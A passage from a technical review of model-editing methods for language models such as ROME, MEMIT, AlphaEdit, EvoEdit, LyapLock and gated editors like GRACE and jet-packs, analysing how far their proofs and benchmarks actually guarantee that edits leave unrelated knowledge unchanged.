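Large overlaps matter most for locality, because a protected fact with an overlap near 1 receives almost the whole edit. In the first layer of four models, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would do the same for Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J.

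The spelling is a more likely explanation. GPT-J runs its attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, so the first feed-forward block receives only the current token. Two names that end in the same token therefore have identical keys there, whatever tokens come before it. Editing methods usually change later layers, where the key reflects more of the name. However, Hu and colleagues found large overlaps between other pairs in those layers.

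They also report that superposition weakens as models grow. Their evidence is kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. But kurtosis stays the same if every overlap becomes ten times as large, so it is a poor measure of the average damage from an edit. The measurements do show that keys overlap in trained models, which is enough for the interference formula to apply. They don't show that the models had run out of dimensions, since 128 keys would easily fit at right angles in a space with thousands.

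Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied the shape that many internal vectors form together. They trained a two-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,048 entities. The entities formed three separate rings, each with all the entities in a different order, and each fact named the neighbour one to four places away in a given direction. The model's internal vectors came to form rings as well. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace correct neighbours with wrong ones, and measured the distortion as

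‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖,

where D and D′ are the tables of distances between all the entities' vectors before and after the edit.

When the wrong answer was one place away from the right one, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. At two places it fell by about 67 points, and the distortion was twelve times as large. At three places it fell by about 76 points, and the loss was just as large on the rings the edit had not targeted. The interference formula explains part of this, because a more distant answer presumably needs a larger residual r, and every protected value moves in proportion to r.

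In a separate experiment, edits that corrected the model's mistakes also lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Distortion explained 90% of the variance in that loss. The same edit produces both the distortion and the loss, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that one causes the other. Nishi and colleagues regard the effect of edit distance as stronger evidence for a causal link, but do not claim a formal proof.

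Their toy network is also far more fragile than a large model, which usually still works after a single edit. To test a large model, they used MEMIT to change Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January. They made 36 edits to each version of the model. The further the new answers were from the correct ones, the more the model's ring of months broke up and the lower it scored on a general reasoning test.

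### Gradients and ripple effects

Key overlap leaves out how the rest of the model uses a value. Gradients include it, because the gradient of an answer's probability lists how that probability responds to a small change in each weight. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compare the gradients for two facts x and y, with questions q and answers a:

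GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y) ).

If an editor takes a small step along the first gradient, the probability of the second answer changes in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. For one matrix and one token, this product is

(kₓᵀk_y) · (gₓᵀg_y),

where g is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. The first factor is the key overlap again, with C as the identity. The second is positive if the same change in the output would make both answers more likely.

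Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, looking at related facts that ought to change with the edit, such as a person's language after a change of citizenship. Gradient similarity between the edited and related facts correlated with success at up to 0.85. It also helped explain some failures. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar, so an edit to one carried over to the other despite the opposite meaning.

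In the paper's appendix, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer's probability on two groups of questions whose answers should have stayed the same. So their measure helps predict whether an edit reaches the facts it should, but there is no evidence that it predicts side effects on protected inputs. One possible reason is that gradients describe very small steps, while ROME and MEMIT make larger changes in a direction that also depends on C.

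### Bounds inside the edited layer

Other researchers have tried to explain the damage from long sequences of edits by the properties of the matrix or of the vectors it produces. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, use the condition number κ of W, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions.) They ask how far an old key would have to move for the edited matrix to return its old value. For a square matrix with an inverse, the bound is

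‖Δk‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ κε / (1 − κε), with ε = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ and κε < 1.

If κ = 100 and the weight change is 0.1% of the size of W, the key has to move by at most 11%. If κ = 500, the bound is 100%, and once κ reaches 1,000 there is no bound. Feed-forward matrices are not square, so the paper's theorem has extra terms, but these also grow with the condition number.

In Llama-2-7B, the condition number rose quickly over a sequence of edits. The largest singular value of the accumulated weight change rose from 7 after ten ROME edits to 58 after 200, and from 23 after 100 MEMIT edits to 935 after 200. The fortyfold rise with MEMIT, while the number of edits only doubled, suggests that the later updates were much larger. Ma and colleagues' method, PRUNE, shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated change, and in their tests it preserved much of the models' general ability.

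The theorem is weaker support for PRUNE than these tests are. It gives only an upper bound on damage, and a higher bound doesn't prove that more damage occurs. The theorem also assumes that k is the shortest key that produces its value, which real keys need not be. Finally, protected keys stay fixed during an edit rather than moving to compensate. Their values change, and the interference formula gives that change exactly, without a condition number.

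Ren and colleagues look at the layer's output h instead of the matrix. They collect h for n inputs and find its principal directions, each with a singular value σᵢ that reflects how much the outputs normally vary along it. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- *Dimensional collapse.* The outputs vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others.
- *Small perturbation.* The edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effect on h.
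- *Local stability.* The principal directions stay roughly the same during the edit.

Let cᵢ be the change in h along direction i. Its size relative to the normal variation is

Rᵢ = √n · |cᵢ| / σᵢ.

For changes of equal size, R is largest where σᵢ is smallest. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 4,922 and the smallest is 0.0000385, so the same absolute change is about 128 million times larger, relative to normal variation, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. If successive edits are in the same direction, R grows in proportion to their number.

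The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of R, and it doesn't show that the model behaves differently. Later layers receive the vector itself, so a tiny absolute change may not affect them, even if the relative change is large. Ren and colleagues accept that a large R "does not directly imply behavioral failure". They also don't assume that edits concentrate their effect in weak directions, or that these directions carry meaning.

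Ren and colleagues rely on correlations over sequences of edits to connect R with behaviour. A higher median R was associated with worse locality for ROME (a rank correlation of −0.91) and MEMIT (−0.73), but not for AlphaEdit (0.03). Both R and the damage tend to grow as edits accumulate, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. The assumption of local stability also breaks down over long sequences, because the weak directions drift rapidly. Ren and colleagues call the framework a falsifiable hypothesis.

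### Through the later layers

An edit leaves everything before the edited layer unchanged. After that layer, each token's running vector carries a disturbance, which the remaining layers transform and attention can pass to other tokens. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) compared internal vectors before and after editing on 80 prompts, half of them unrelated to the edited facts. The main changes began at the edited layer and continued through later layers.

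The standard way to limit the final effect uses Lipschitz bounds. A function g has Lipschitz bound L if

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b.

Suppose the edit is in layer m of a model with N layers. Layer m + 1 can enlarge the disturbance by a factor of at most Lₘ₊₁, the next layer can enlarge the result by at most Lₘ₊₂, and so on. Take f(x) to be the vectors that leave the last layer, and measure a difference by its largest size at any token. With the interference formula, this gives

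‖f′(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ Lₘ₊₁ · Lₘ₊₂ · … · L_N · ‖r‖ · max |k′ᵀC⁻¹k| / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where the maximum runs over the keys k′ of all tokens in the prompt. If every factor is finite, this is a real locality guarantee, and it holds for inputs that nobody has tested.

The product of these bounds can become very large. Attention and feed-forward blocks add their output to their input, so a block with Lipschitz bound b has a combined bound of 1 + b. If b = 1, the bound doubles at every block. Thirty-two later layers contain 64 blocks, so the product is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Even with b = 0.1, the product is about 446, so an overlap of 1/64 allows a change of up to about seven times the size of r.

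*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the sensitivity of standard attention has no finite bound for inputs of unlimited size. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes several bounds that hold within a limited region. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives a bound for a single attention layer that grows with the square root of the text's length. Measured sensitivity grew with the fourth root on real text in BERT and GPT-2, but specially constructed inputs came close to the square root. For 10,000 tokens, the growth factor per layer is 10 with the fourth root and 100 with the square root.

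Models can be trained to have a small bound, but they predict less accurately. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the weights of a transformer with 145 million parameters and replaced the components that have no finite bound. With a total bound of 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. They also trained one that matched the ordinary model, but its bound was 10²⁶⁴.

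That number greatly exaggerates what the network does in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any of the model's internal vectors was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The product of bounds assumes that every layer stretches the disturbance as much as it can, but real disturbances may shrink or cancel. A huge bound therefore means only that this method can't prove an edit stays local, and is not evidence that the edit spreads.

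A bound based only on the size of a weight change also ignores its direction, which can matter a great deal. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) measured one side effect of MEMIT with a ratio that stays near 1 if nothing has changed. The full edit, spread over five layers, lowered the ratio to 0.62, while another weight change of the same size had no effect. Each layer's update had almost no effect on its own. The five separate effects added up to a fall of about 0.03, compared with 0.38 when the updates were applied together, so testing the layers one at a time would have missed the problem.

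If a disturbance is multiplied by 10²⁶⁴, it would have to start smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁶ to keep the final change below 0.01. That is far below the smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵. Only a disturbance of exactly zero stays the same when multiplied, and null-space edits try to produce a zero disturbance for the preserved keys.

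## Do null-space edits keep their promise?

A null-space edit changes a weight matrix only along directions that the preserved keys don't use. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2025), which introduced the best-known method of this kind, proves that such an edit leaves the matrix's outputs on those keys exactly the same. The proof is correct, but in real models its condition usually holds only for an edit that changes nothing, so AlphaEdit relies on an approximation that the proof doesn't cover.

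### How AlphaEdit works

MEMIT chooses a weight change by trading off error on the new facts against error on the old ones. AlphaEdit drops the error on old facts from the calculation and restricts the weight change instead. It has four steps.

1. *Sample the preserved keys.* Run facts from Wikipedia through the model and store 100,000 keys as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. *Decompose.* Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ. This matrix has one row and one column for each entry of a key (14,336 in Llama 3 8B), so it is much smaller than K₀. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the sampled keys along its eigenvector.
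3. *Build the projector.* Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above a threshold, make the rest the columns of a matrix Û, and set P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P keeps only the part of it that lies along the remaining directions.
4. *Solve.* The weight change has the form ΔP. Choose the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term makes the edit, the second keeps the weight change small, and the third discourages it from disturbing earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

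ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The projector depends only on the sample, so one calculation serves for every later edit.

### What the proof covers

Suppose P keeps only eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. Then PK₀K₀ᵀP = 0. The left side is PK₀ times its own transpose, which can vanish only if PK₀ = 0. Therefore

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀.

This holds for Δ of any size, so the outputs on K₀ stay the same after any number of such edits. A weight change that has no effect on the sampled keys also has no effect on any weighted sum of them, so the result extends to unsampled keys that are such sums.

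A prompt has one key per token, and the guarantee extends to the model's answer only if it covers every key. In "What sports team does Messi play for?", a disturbance could start at a single uncovered token and spread through attention to the last token. AlphaEdit edits several layers (five in Llama 3 8B), and the guarantee must cover every key in each of them. If it does, the answer stays exactly the same however many layers follow, and the argument needs no Lipschitz bound.

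The guarantee doesn't cover all inputs. Computer code may produce keys unlike any in the Wikipedia sample. Facts that earlier edits inserted aren't in K₀ either, and AlphaEdit penalises changes to their values but doesn't prevent them. No projector can protect other facts that share the edited subject's key, such as the UK's capital after an edit to its prime minister.

The guarantee also limits which edits are possible. If the edited key is a weighted sum of sampled keys, its projection onto the null space is zero and no null-space edit can change its value. An edit works only through the part of its key that is not a weighted sum of sampled keys, and that part shrinks as the sample covers ordinary text better.

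### The missing null space

With enough sampled keys, nothing is left over. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, which means that all its eigenvalues are positive and it has an inverse. If a weight change satisfies ΔW K₀ = 0, then

ΔW = ΔW K₀K₀ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹ = 0.

The only exact null-space edit is then no edit at all.

AlphaEdit avoids this by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give the threshold as 0.01 in a footnote, and Liu and colleagues give 0.02. With either threshold, PK₀ is no longer zero, so the one-line proof fails at its last step.

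A small example shows how much can go wrong. Let C be K₀K₀ᵀ divided by the number of sampled keys, which rescales the eigenvalues but does not change the eigenvectors. Suppose keys have three entries and C has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.01 along the three axes. The entries of a sampled key are typically about 2, 1 and 0.1 in size. A threshold of 0.02 discards the first two directions and keeps the third.

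Now take an edited key k = (1, 0, 0.1) and a protected key k′ = (0, 1, 0.1). They are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.01. But both have the projection (0, 0, 0.1), and the edit acts on a key only through its projection, so

ΔPk = ΔPk′ for every Δ.

The protected value moves exactly as much as the edited one, and regularisation shrinks both changes equally. If the penalty on the size of the weight change has weight λ, a single edit achieves 0.01/(0.01 + λ) of the change it aims for, which is half when λ = 0.01 and about 1% when λ = 1.

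ROME does slightly better on the same keys. By the interference formula, the protected value receives

(k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k) = 1/1.25 = 80%

of the edited value's change. Over the sample as a whole, an exact edit that has to pass through the projector can never beat ROME, which already moves the sampled values as little as any exact edit can.

The threshold does leave a weaker guarantee. Along every direction that P keeps, the sampled keys have an average squared component of at most τ, the threshold for C. It follows that

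average of ‖ΔW k‖² over the sampled keys ≤ τ · ‖ΔW‖².

This bound guarantees locality only on average and only for the output of one matrix, and it is useful only if the weight change is small. In the example, the projector shortens the edited key to length 0.1, so an exact edit, which changes the edited value by r, needs a weight change ten times the size of r. The bound then allows a root-mean-square change in the sampled values of about 1.4 times the length of r. The actual change is 1.0 times that length, compared with 0.89 for ROME.

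### Leakage in practice

Liu and colleagues measured leakage as

‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − V₀‖, where V₀ = WK₀ holds the original values.

Over 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero, grew as the edits accumulated and was often larger than MEMIT's, with or without the term for earlier edits. A difference between the methods helps explain this: MEMIT penalises leakage directly, whereas AlphaEdit removed that penalty on the assumption that the projector had made it unnecessary.

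AlphaEdit's original results already gave reason to doubt that its edits leave other knowledge unchanged. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, Fang and colleagues reported that 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits had succeeded, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On CounterFact's lenient locality test, AlphaEdit scored 67.9%, the best result among the editors they compared, and MEMIT scored 51.6%. But the unedited model scored 89.5%, and edits with no effect on other knowledge would not have lowered that score by 22 points.

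The projector P may explain little of AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions in Llama 3 8B Instruct had eigenvalues above the default threshold. P was therefore close to the identity matrix, which leaves every weight change as it is. AlphaEdit also penalizes the size of the weight change, and disabling P made little difference to edit success, generality or locality over most of the range of penalty strengths they tried. The penalty had a much larger effect, with the edited model performing very badly at a strength of 0.00001 and well at 10.

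Another of their experiments supports the same reading. FisherEdit, their own method, has no projector and penalises changes to some weights more than others. As a control, they ran it with an equal penalty on every weight, which is close to AlphaEdit without P. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, the average of the three scores was 87.71 for the control and 87.73 for AlphaEdit. Locality alone was 72.2% for the control and 73.3% for AlphaEdit.

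These comparisons are good evidence about benchmark scores, but a few dozen directions can still account for much of a typical key's length, so the projector might prevent some damage that CounterFact doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues also tried making the projector stronger by lowering the threshold. Locality improved, but edit success and generality fell sharply, because the edits need the same directions that ordinary keys use.

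Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran AlphaEdit's released code. Their scores for edit success, generality and locality were close to the published ones (e.g. 69.0% locality on Llama 3 8B). They could not reproduce the score for the consistency of longer generated texts, which was 32.4 in the original paper and 3.4 in their run. Performance remained stable up to 3,000 edits, the largest number in the original evaluation, and degraded after about 5,000.

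AlphaEdit also transferred unevenly to newer models. In Llama 3.2 1B, locality fell from 85% to 60% after editing. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the uneven results to assumptions about model architecture that AlphaEdit shares with ROME and MEMIT. They also found that long sequences of ordinary factual edits harmed general abilities and changed how models behaved on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound similar.

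### Protecting earlier edits

Most replies to these problems start from the keys of past edits. A history-aware editor adds them to the knowledge it tries to preserve. For MEMIT, the update for edit number t becomes

ΔWₜ = rₜkₜᵀ (kₜkₜᵀ + Σ kₛkₛᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all earlier edits s. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, an editor without this term had no successful edits left after 2,000, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped to 10. With the term, 95.6% of the edits succeeded and the MMLU score was 59.8.

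It is easy to see why remembering past edits protects them, but less clear why it should protect everything else. Liu and colleagues answer with a theorem. The total weight change after any number of edits (two or more) is smaller with the history term than without it:

‖Σ ΔWₜ with history‖ < ‖Σ ΔWₜ without history‖.

A smaller weight change lowers the upper bound on leakage in the inequality above. The same inequality holds for an editor without a projector, with the largest eigenvalue of C in place of τ. But the theorem only compares two editors and gives no absolute bound for either.

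It also assumes that no two weight changes partly cancel, meaning that the sum of their entry-by-entry products is never negative. If edits pointed in independent directions, about half of all pairs would violate this assumption. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail badly when several edits share a subject, or when the edit is made at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". With edits at the last token, the history-aware editor's success rate on Llama 3 was only 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000.

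BetaEdit, the paper's own method, puts the penalty on K₀ back into AlphaEdit's objective and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits to account for the keys edited so far. After 10,000 single edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact, its success rate was still 73%, and the model's MMLU score was 57.4. AlphaEdit's success rate had dropped to zero by 5,000 edits, even with its history term. MEMIT with a history term and no projector was still at 87% after 5,000 edits, but it too had collapsed by 10,000. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT, with 96% after 5,000 edits compared with MEMIT's 75%.

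BetaEdit's locality was much less impressive. The share of unrelated questions that Llama 3 answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 10.2% over the 10,000 edits.

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, update the projector after every edit. Once an edit with keys Kₜ is in place, they find perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of PKₜ, collect them in a matrix Q and set

P_new = P − QQᵀ.

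This makes P_new Kₜ = 0, so no later edit can change the layer's output on those keys. That part of the guarantee is exact, even if the first projector was only approximate. It also seems to matter in practice. Between the 100th and the 2,000th edit to Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the first 100 edited facts fell by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit.

This kind of protection removes one direction from the space available for editing with every edit that has an independent key, so a layer whose keys have 14,336 entries can take at most 14,336 such edits before P becomes zero. A more immediate problem is that an edited subject's projected key becomes zero, so the same key can't be edited again. After an edit that makes Boris Johnson the prime minister, EvoEdit could not use the UK's key in that layer to replace him with a successor or to correct the UK's currency. Lyu and colleagues note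 that their test data do not control for how closely successive edits are related.

EvoEdit's theorem about the original knowledge has the same weakness as AlphaEdit's. According to the theorem, P removes exactly the directions used by K₀ and by all the edited keys. The proof begins with a formula that requires the sampled keys to be linearly independent, which is impossible for 100,000 keys with 14,336 entries each. If K₀ has full rank, the correct projector is zero, and EvoEdit could make no edits.

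A second theorem bounds the distance between the projector EvoEdit uses and the ideal one, but the bound may be as large as 1, the maximum distance between any two projectors. When the ideal projector is zero, the distance is 1 as long as EvoEdit has any direction left to edit in. The proof also has a gap because it drops a positive term for errors carried over from earlier edits, which an upper bound has to account for.

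### Curvature instead of keys

Even when two keys overlap, an edit may not affect the model's answer, because later layers can be insensitive to the change. CrispEdit, a 2026 method by Ikram and colleagues, therefore uses the model's loss to find harmless directions. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how sharply the loss on general capabilities curves as the weights move in each direction, and confines edits to directions where the curvature is close to zero.

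FisherEdit rests on a similar idea, and its derivation shows what kind of guarantee curvature can give. Let u be the list of all weight changes. Averaged over a reference set of inputs, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is

½ uᵀFu + terms that shrink faster than ‖u‖²,

where the Fisher matrix F describes the curvature. The formula concerns the model's final predictions, so it takes the later layers into account, unlike a bound on leakage. Doubling a small weight change roughly quadruples the divergence.

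But this applies to sufficiently small edits, without specifying how small. The function u⁴ has zero curvature at u = 0, yet it reaches 16 at u = 2. So even an edit entirely in directions of zero curvature could change the predictions through the terms the approximation omits. CrispEdit also requires choosing a threshold below which curvature counts as zero. FisherEdit instead uses a penalty based only on the diagonal of F, estimated from 1,000 test questions. Both may be good ways to choose an edit, but neither calculation gives a bound on side effects.

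### LyapLock's budget for leakage

If leakage can't be zero, an editor might at least keep it within a budget. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, set out to do this and describe their method as the first editing framework with rigorous theoretical guarantees. Their preservation loss is the square of BetaEdit's leakage. After batch t of the edits, it is

PL(t) = ‖W(t)K₀ − V₀‖²,

where K₀ again holds 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia text. The constraint is

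lim sup (1/T) · Σ PL(t) ≤ D as T → ∞,

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. LyapLock thus aims to bound the average loss over a sequence of edits that never ends. D is set at 60 times the loss after the first edit. Because the loss is squared, this lets the sampled values move about 7.7 times as far as they did after that edit.

The editor enforces the budget by adjusting a weight w, which determines how much preservation counts against the accuracy of the edits. It starts at 1 and changes after every batch:

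w ← max( w + (PL(t) − D)/D, 1 ).

If the loss is twice the budget, w rises by 1, and the next update puts more emphasis on preservation. If the loss is below the budget, w falls again. Adding up these changes over T batches gives

average loss ≤ D · (1 + (w after T batches − 1)/T).

If w has risen from 1 to 11 after 100 batches, the average loss so far is at most 1.1 times D. In the long run, the average stays within D as long as w grows more slowly than the number of batches.

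Wang and colleagues show in their appendix that the constraint holds if w grows slowly enough, but they don't prove that it does. A further step assumes that the loss has a finite maximum. The update they use also contains a term for the accuracy of all earlier edits, which is missing from the problem they start from. This term covers more facts with every batch, so w might have to keep rising just to hold the loss steady. In their experiments, the loss did stay within the budget for 10,000 edits on each of three models.

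Even if the condition holds, the bound doesn't limit the loss after any particular batch, so the model could be badly damaged for a while and recover later. The bound also adds up the movement across all the sampled keys, so a single key could account for all of it. That key's value would then move about 316 times as far as the root-mean-square movement, since √100,000 ≈ 316. The bound doesn't cover keys outside the sample or the effect on the model's answers.

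LyapLock and EvoEdit preserve more than AlphaEdit over long sequences of edits. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The two teams ran AlphaEdit separately, and locality is the lenient score.

| Method | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7% | 9% | 90% |
| AlphaEdit, run by Wang and colleagues | 73% | 62% | 53% |
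| LyapLock | 95% | 82% | 69% |
| AlphaEdit, run by Lyu and colleagues | 67% | 58% | 52% |
| EvoEdit | 98% | 91% | 64% |

AlphaEdit scored near 50%, which is what a model would get by choosing at random between the old answer and the inserted one, so it had lost almost all its locality on this test. LyapLock did much better, but its locality still fell by 21 points while its preservation loss stayed within the budget.

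## Can a gate confine an edit?

Null-space edits change the original weights and rarely achieve a disturbance of exactly zero. A gated edit leaves those weights unchanged and adds a separate correction that applies only to inputs close to the edited one. For all other inputs the disturbance is exactly zero, so a proof of locality needs some reason to believe that the gate will stay off when it should, but no bound on the later layers.

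### Three kinds of gate

SERAC keeps its edits as text outside the model, as SCR does, and puts its gate in front of the whole model. For each new input, a scope classifier estimates the probability that the input is in each stored edit's scope. If the highest probability is below 0.5, SERAC uses the original model's output. Otherwise, it gives the input and the most relevant edit to a separate model and uses that model's output. Since SERAC only adds edits to a list, making them one at a time gives the same system as making them all at once.

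No theorem covers the scope classifier, so SERAC's locality depends on how often the classifier is right. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on inputs that resembled an edit but lay outside its scope. The classifier rejected 96.7% of them in a question-answering task, but only 70.6% in a fact-checking task. In fact-checking, SERAC changed 25% of the outputs that should have stayed the same when its classifier compared a single vector for each sentence, and 7% when the classifier read both sentences together. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that a single vector may not capture the difference between 105,000 deaths and 111,000. When the classifier wrongly accepts an input, SERAC uses the second model, which gave the right output for only 4% of the difficult out-of-scope questions.

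Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, move the gate inside the model. Each GRACE edit stores a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a radius εᵢ. The key is the vector that entered a chosen layer when the model read the edited prompt, and training adjusts the value until the later layers produce the right answer from it. When a new prompt arrives with the vector h, GRACE finds the nearest key and sets

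layer output = vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and the original layer's output otherwise.

In a language model, it makes this replacement only at the last token of the prompt.

Later edits can change the radii. If a new edit lands near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius. If the answers differ, it adds a second key and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Storing "Theresa May" for the 2018 question could therefore shrink the region around the question about the current prime minister.

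The jet-pack block of Sutton and colleagues does something similar with ordinary network operations:

J(x) = x + W₂ · ReLU(W₁ρ(x) + b), with ρ(x) = (x − μ) / ‖x − μ‖.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector μ is the average over a sample of ordinary text, so ρ(x) is the direction in which x departs from the average. Each edit has one row of W₁, which acts as its detector, and one column of W₂, which holds its correction. If τ is the value of ρ at the last token of the edited prompt, the detector computes

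ReLU( α · (⟨ρ(x), τ⟩ − 1 + θ) ).

The jet-pack's response is zero unless the cosine between ρ(x) and τ is above 1 − θ. Sutton and colleagues use θ = 0.005 and α = 10,000, so the detector fires only when ρ(x) is within about 5.7° of τ. For vectors of length 1, this means a distance of less than 0.1, which makes a jet-pack much like GRACE with a fixed radius. Unlike GRACE, the jet-pack responds gradually, rising from 0 at the edge of the region to 50 at τ, so an input near the edge receives only part of the correction.

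Other gates are possible. Some repairs to small ReLU networks, for example, use the network's own linear regions.

### What an inactive gate guarantees

Suppose a jet-pack's detectors stay off at every token of a prompt. The block then adds a vector of zeros at each token, so every vector that leaves it is the same as in the original model. The later layers do the same calculation as before and give the same probabilities for the next token. With the same random draw, the model picks the same token. If the detectors stay off for that token as well, the argument repeats, and so on to the end of the answer. In short:

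if the gate is off at every token of the prompt and the answer, then f′ and f give identical outputs.

This holds for untested inputs, for any number of edits and at any depth in the model. It doesn't depend on a sample of preserved keys. SERAC and GRACE have the same property, although they check their gates at different points.

An operator can also log the state of the gate for each query. If the log shows that the gate stayed off throughout, the edits had no effect on that answer. If the gate fired, the operator can use the log to identify the edit responsible and check whether it should have applied. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that GRACE's entries can be inspected and removed without changing the model. But the log exists only after the query has run, so the operator can't use it to predict how often the gate will fire by mistake.

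The guarantee doesn't extend to edits written into an existing layer. Sutton and colleagues' in-place method finds the neuron with the smallest incoming weights and overwrites it with the detector and correction. This removes the neuron's original contribution for every input, even if the detector never fires. The model's own activation function may also return a value near zero where ReLU would return exactly zero. In Llama and Mamba, the layer has no constant term to hold the threshold, so the edit must approximate one.

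These effects are small in practice. Sutton and colleagues found that a single in-place edit raised perplexity on the original model's own output by 0.07% in Llama 3 8B and 0.08% in GPT-J, compared with 3.6% and 6.8% for ROME. On a short science test, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 48.9% to 48.4% after an in-place edit. It fell by the same amount when they deleted the neuron and inserted nothing, so the missing neuron explains the loss.

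After the gate fires once, the guarantee also stops covering the rest of the text, because the correction changes the vector at one token and that change can affect every later token through attention. This can happen even when the gate makes no mistake. The model processes text from left to right, so any text that begins with the edited prompt triggers the jet-pack at the prompt's last token. If someone asks who the UK prime minister is and then asks about Messi's team, the gate has already fired by the time the model processes the second question. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the answer about Messi, though that answer may well be the same as before.

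### The selectivity theorem

Sutton and colleagues' bound on false firings depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's internal vectors. To define it exactly, let x and y be the vectors for two prompts drawn independently from a distribution D. For a threshold δ, the intrinsic dimension is

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ Pr[ ⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ ].

For vectors of length 1, ⟨x − y, y⟩ is the cosine of the angle between x and y, minus 1, so the dimension is high if two random prompts rarely have nearly parallel vectors. The −1 in the formula for dimension makes points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball have dimension d when δ = 0.

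For any edited prompt, the bound is

Pr[detector fires] ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2), with n taken at δ = 2θ(θ − 2).

The proof is short:

1. The detector fires only for vectors within a certain angle of τ. With θ = 0.005, this angle is 5.7°.
2. If two prompts both set it off, their vectors are at most twice that angle apart. Their cosine is then at least 2(1 − θ)² − 1 = 1 + δ, which is about 0.98.
3. The prompts are independent, so the probability that both set it off is Pr[detector fires]². This can't exceed the probability that two random prompts have a cosine of at least 1 + δ, which is 2^(−(1+n)) by definition. Taking square roots gives the bound.

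At dimension 40, the bound is 2^(−20.5), or about 7 in 10 million. Over a billion prompts, one edit would then fire falsely at most about 670 times on average. With 4,000 edits, the separate bounds add up to at most about a 0.3% chance per prompt that at least one edit fires falsely.

The models that Sutton and colleagues tested have much lower dimensions. In layer 18 of GPT-J, the estimate is 16.7, which gives a bound of about 0.2% for one edit, or 2.2 million firings in a billion prompts. The bounds for 4,000 edits add up to 8.7, and since no probability can exceed 1, the theorem sets no limit on the whole set. In the space that GRACE uses, the estimated dimension is 13.9, which gives a bound of about 0.6% for one edit. The jet-pack does better here because it subtracts the average vector μ, which spreads the directions out.

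Measured false-firing rates are far lower than the bounds. Sutton and colleagues put 10,000 CounterFact edits into one jet-pack and counted a false firing whenever any of the 10,000 detectors responded to a prompt. They tested about 19,500 pieces of Wikipedia text and 10,877 other CounterFact prompts.

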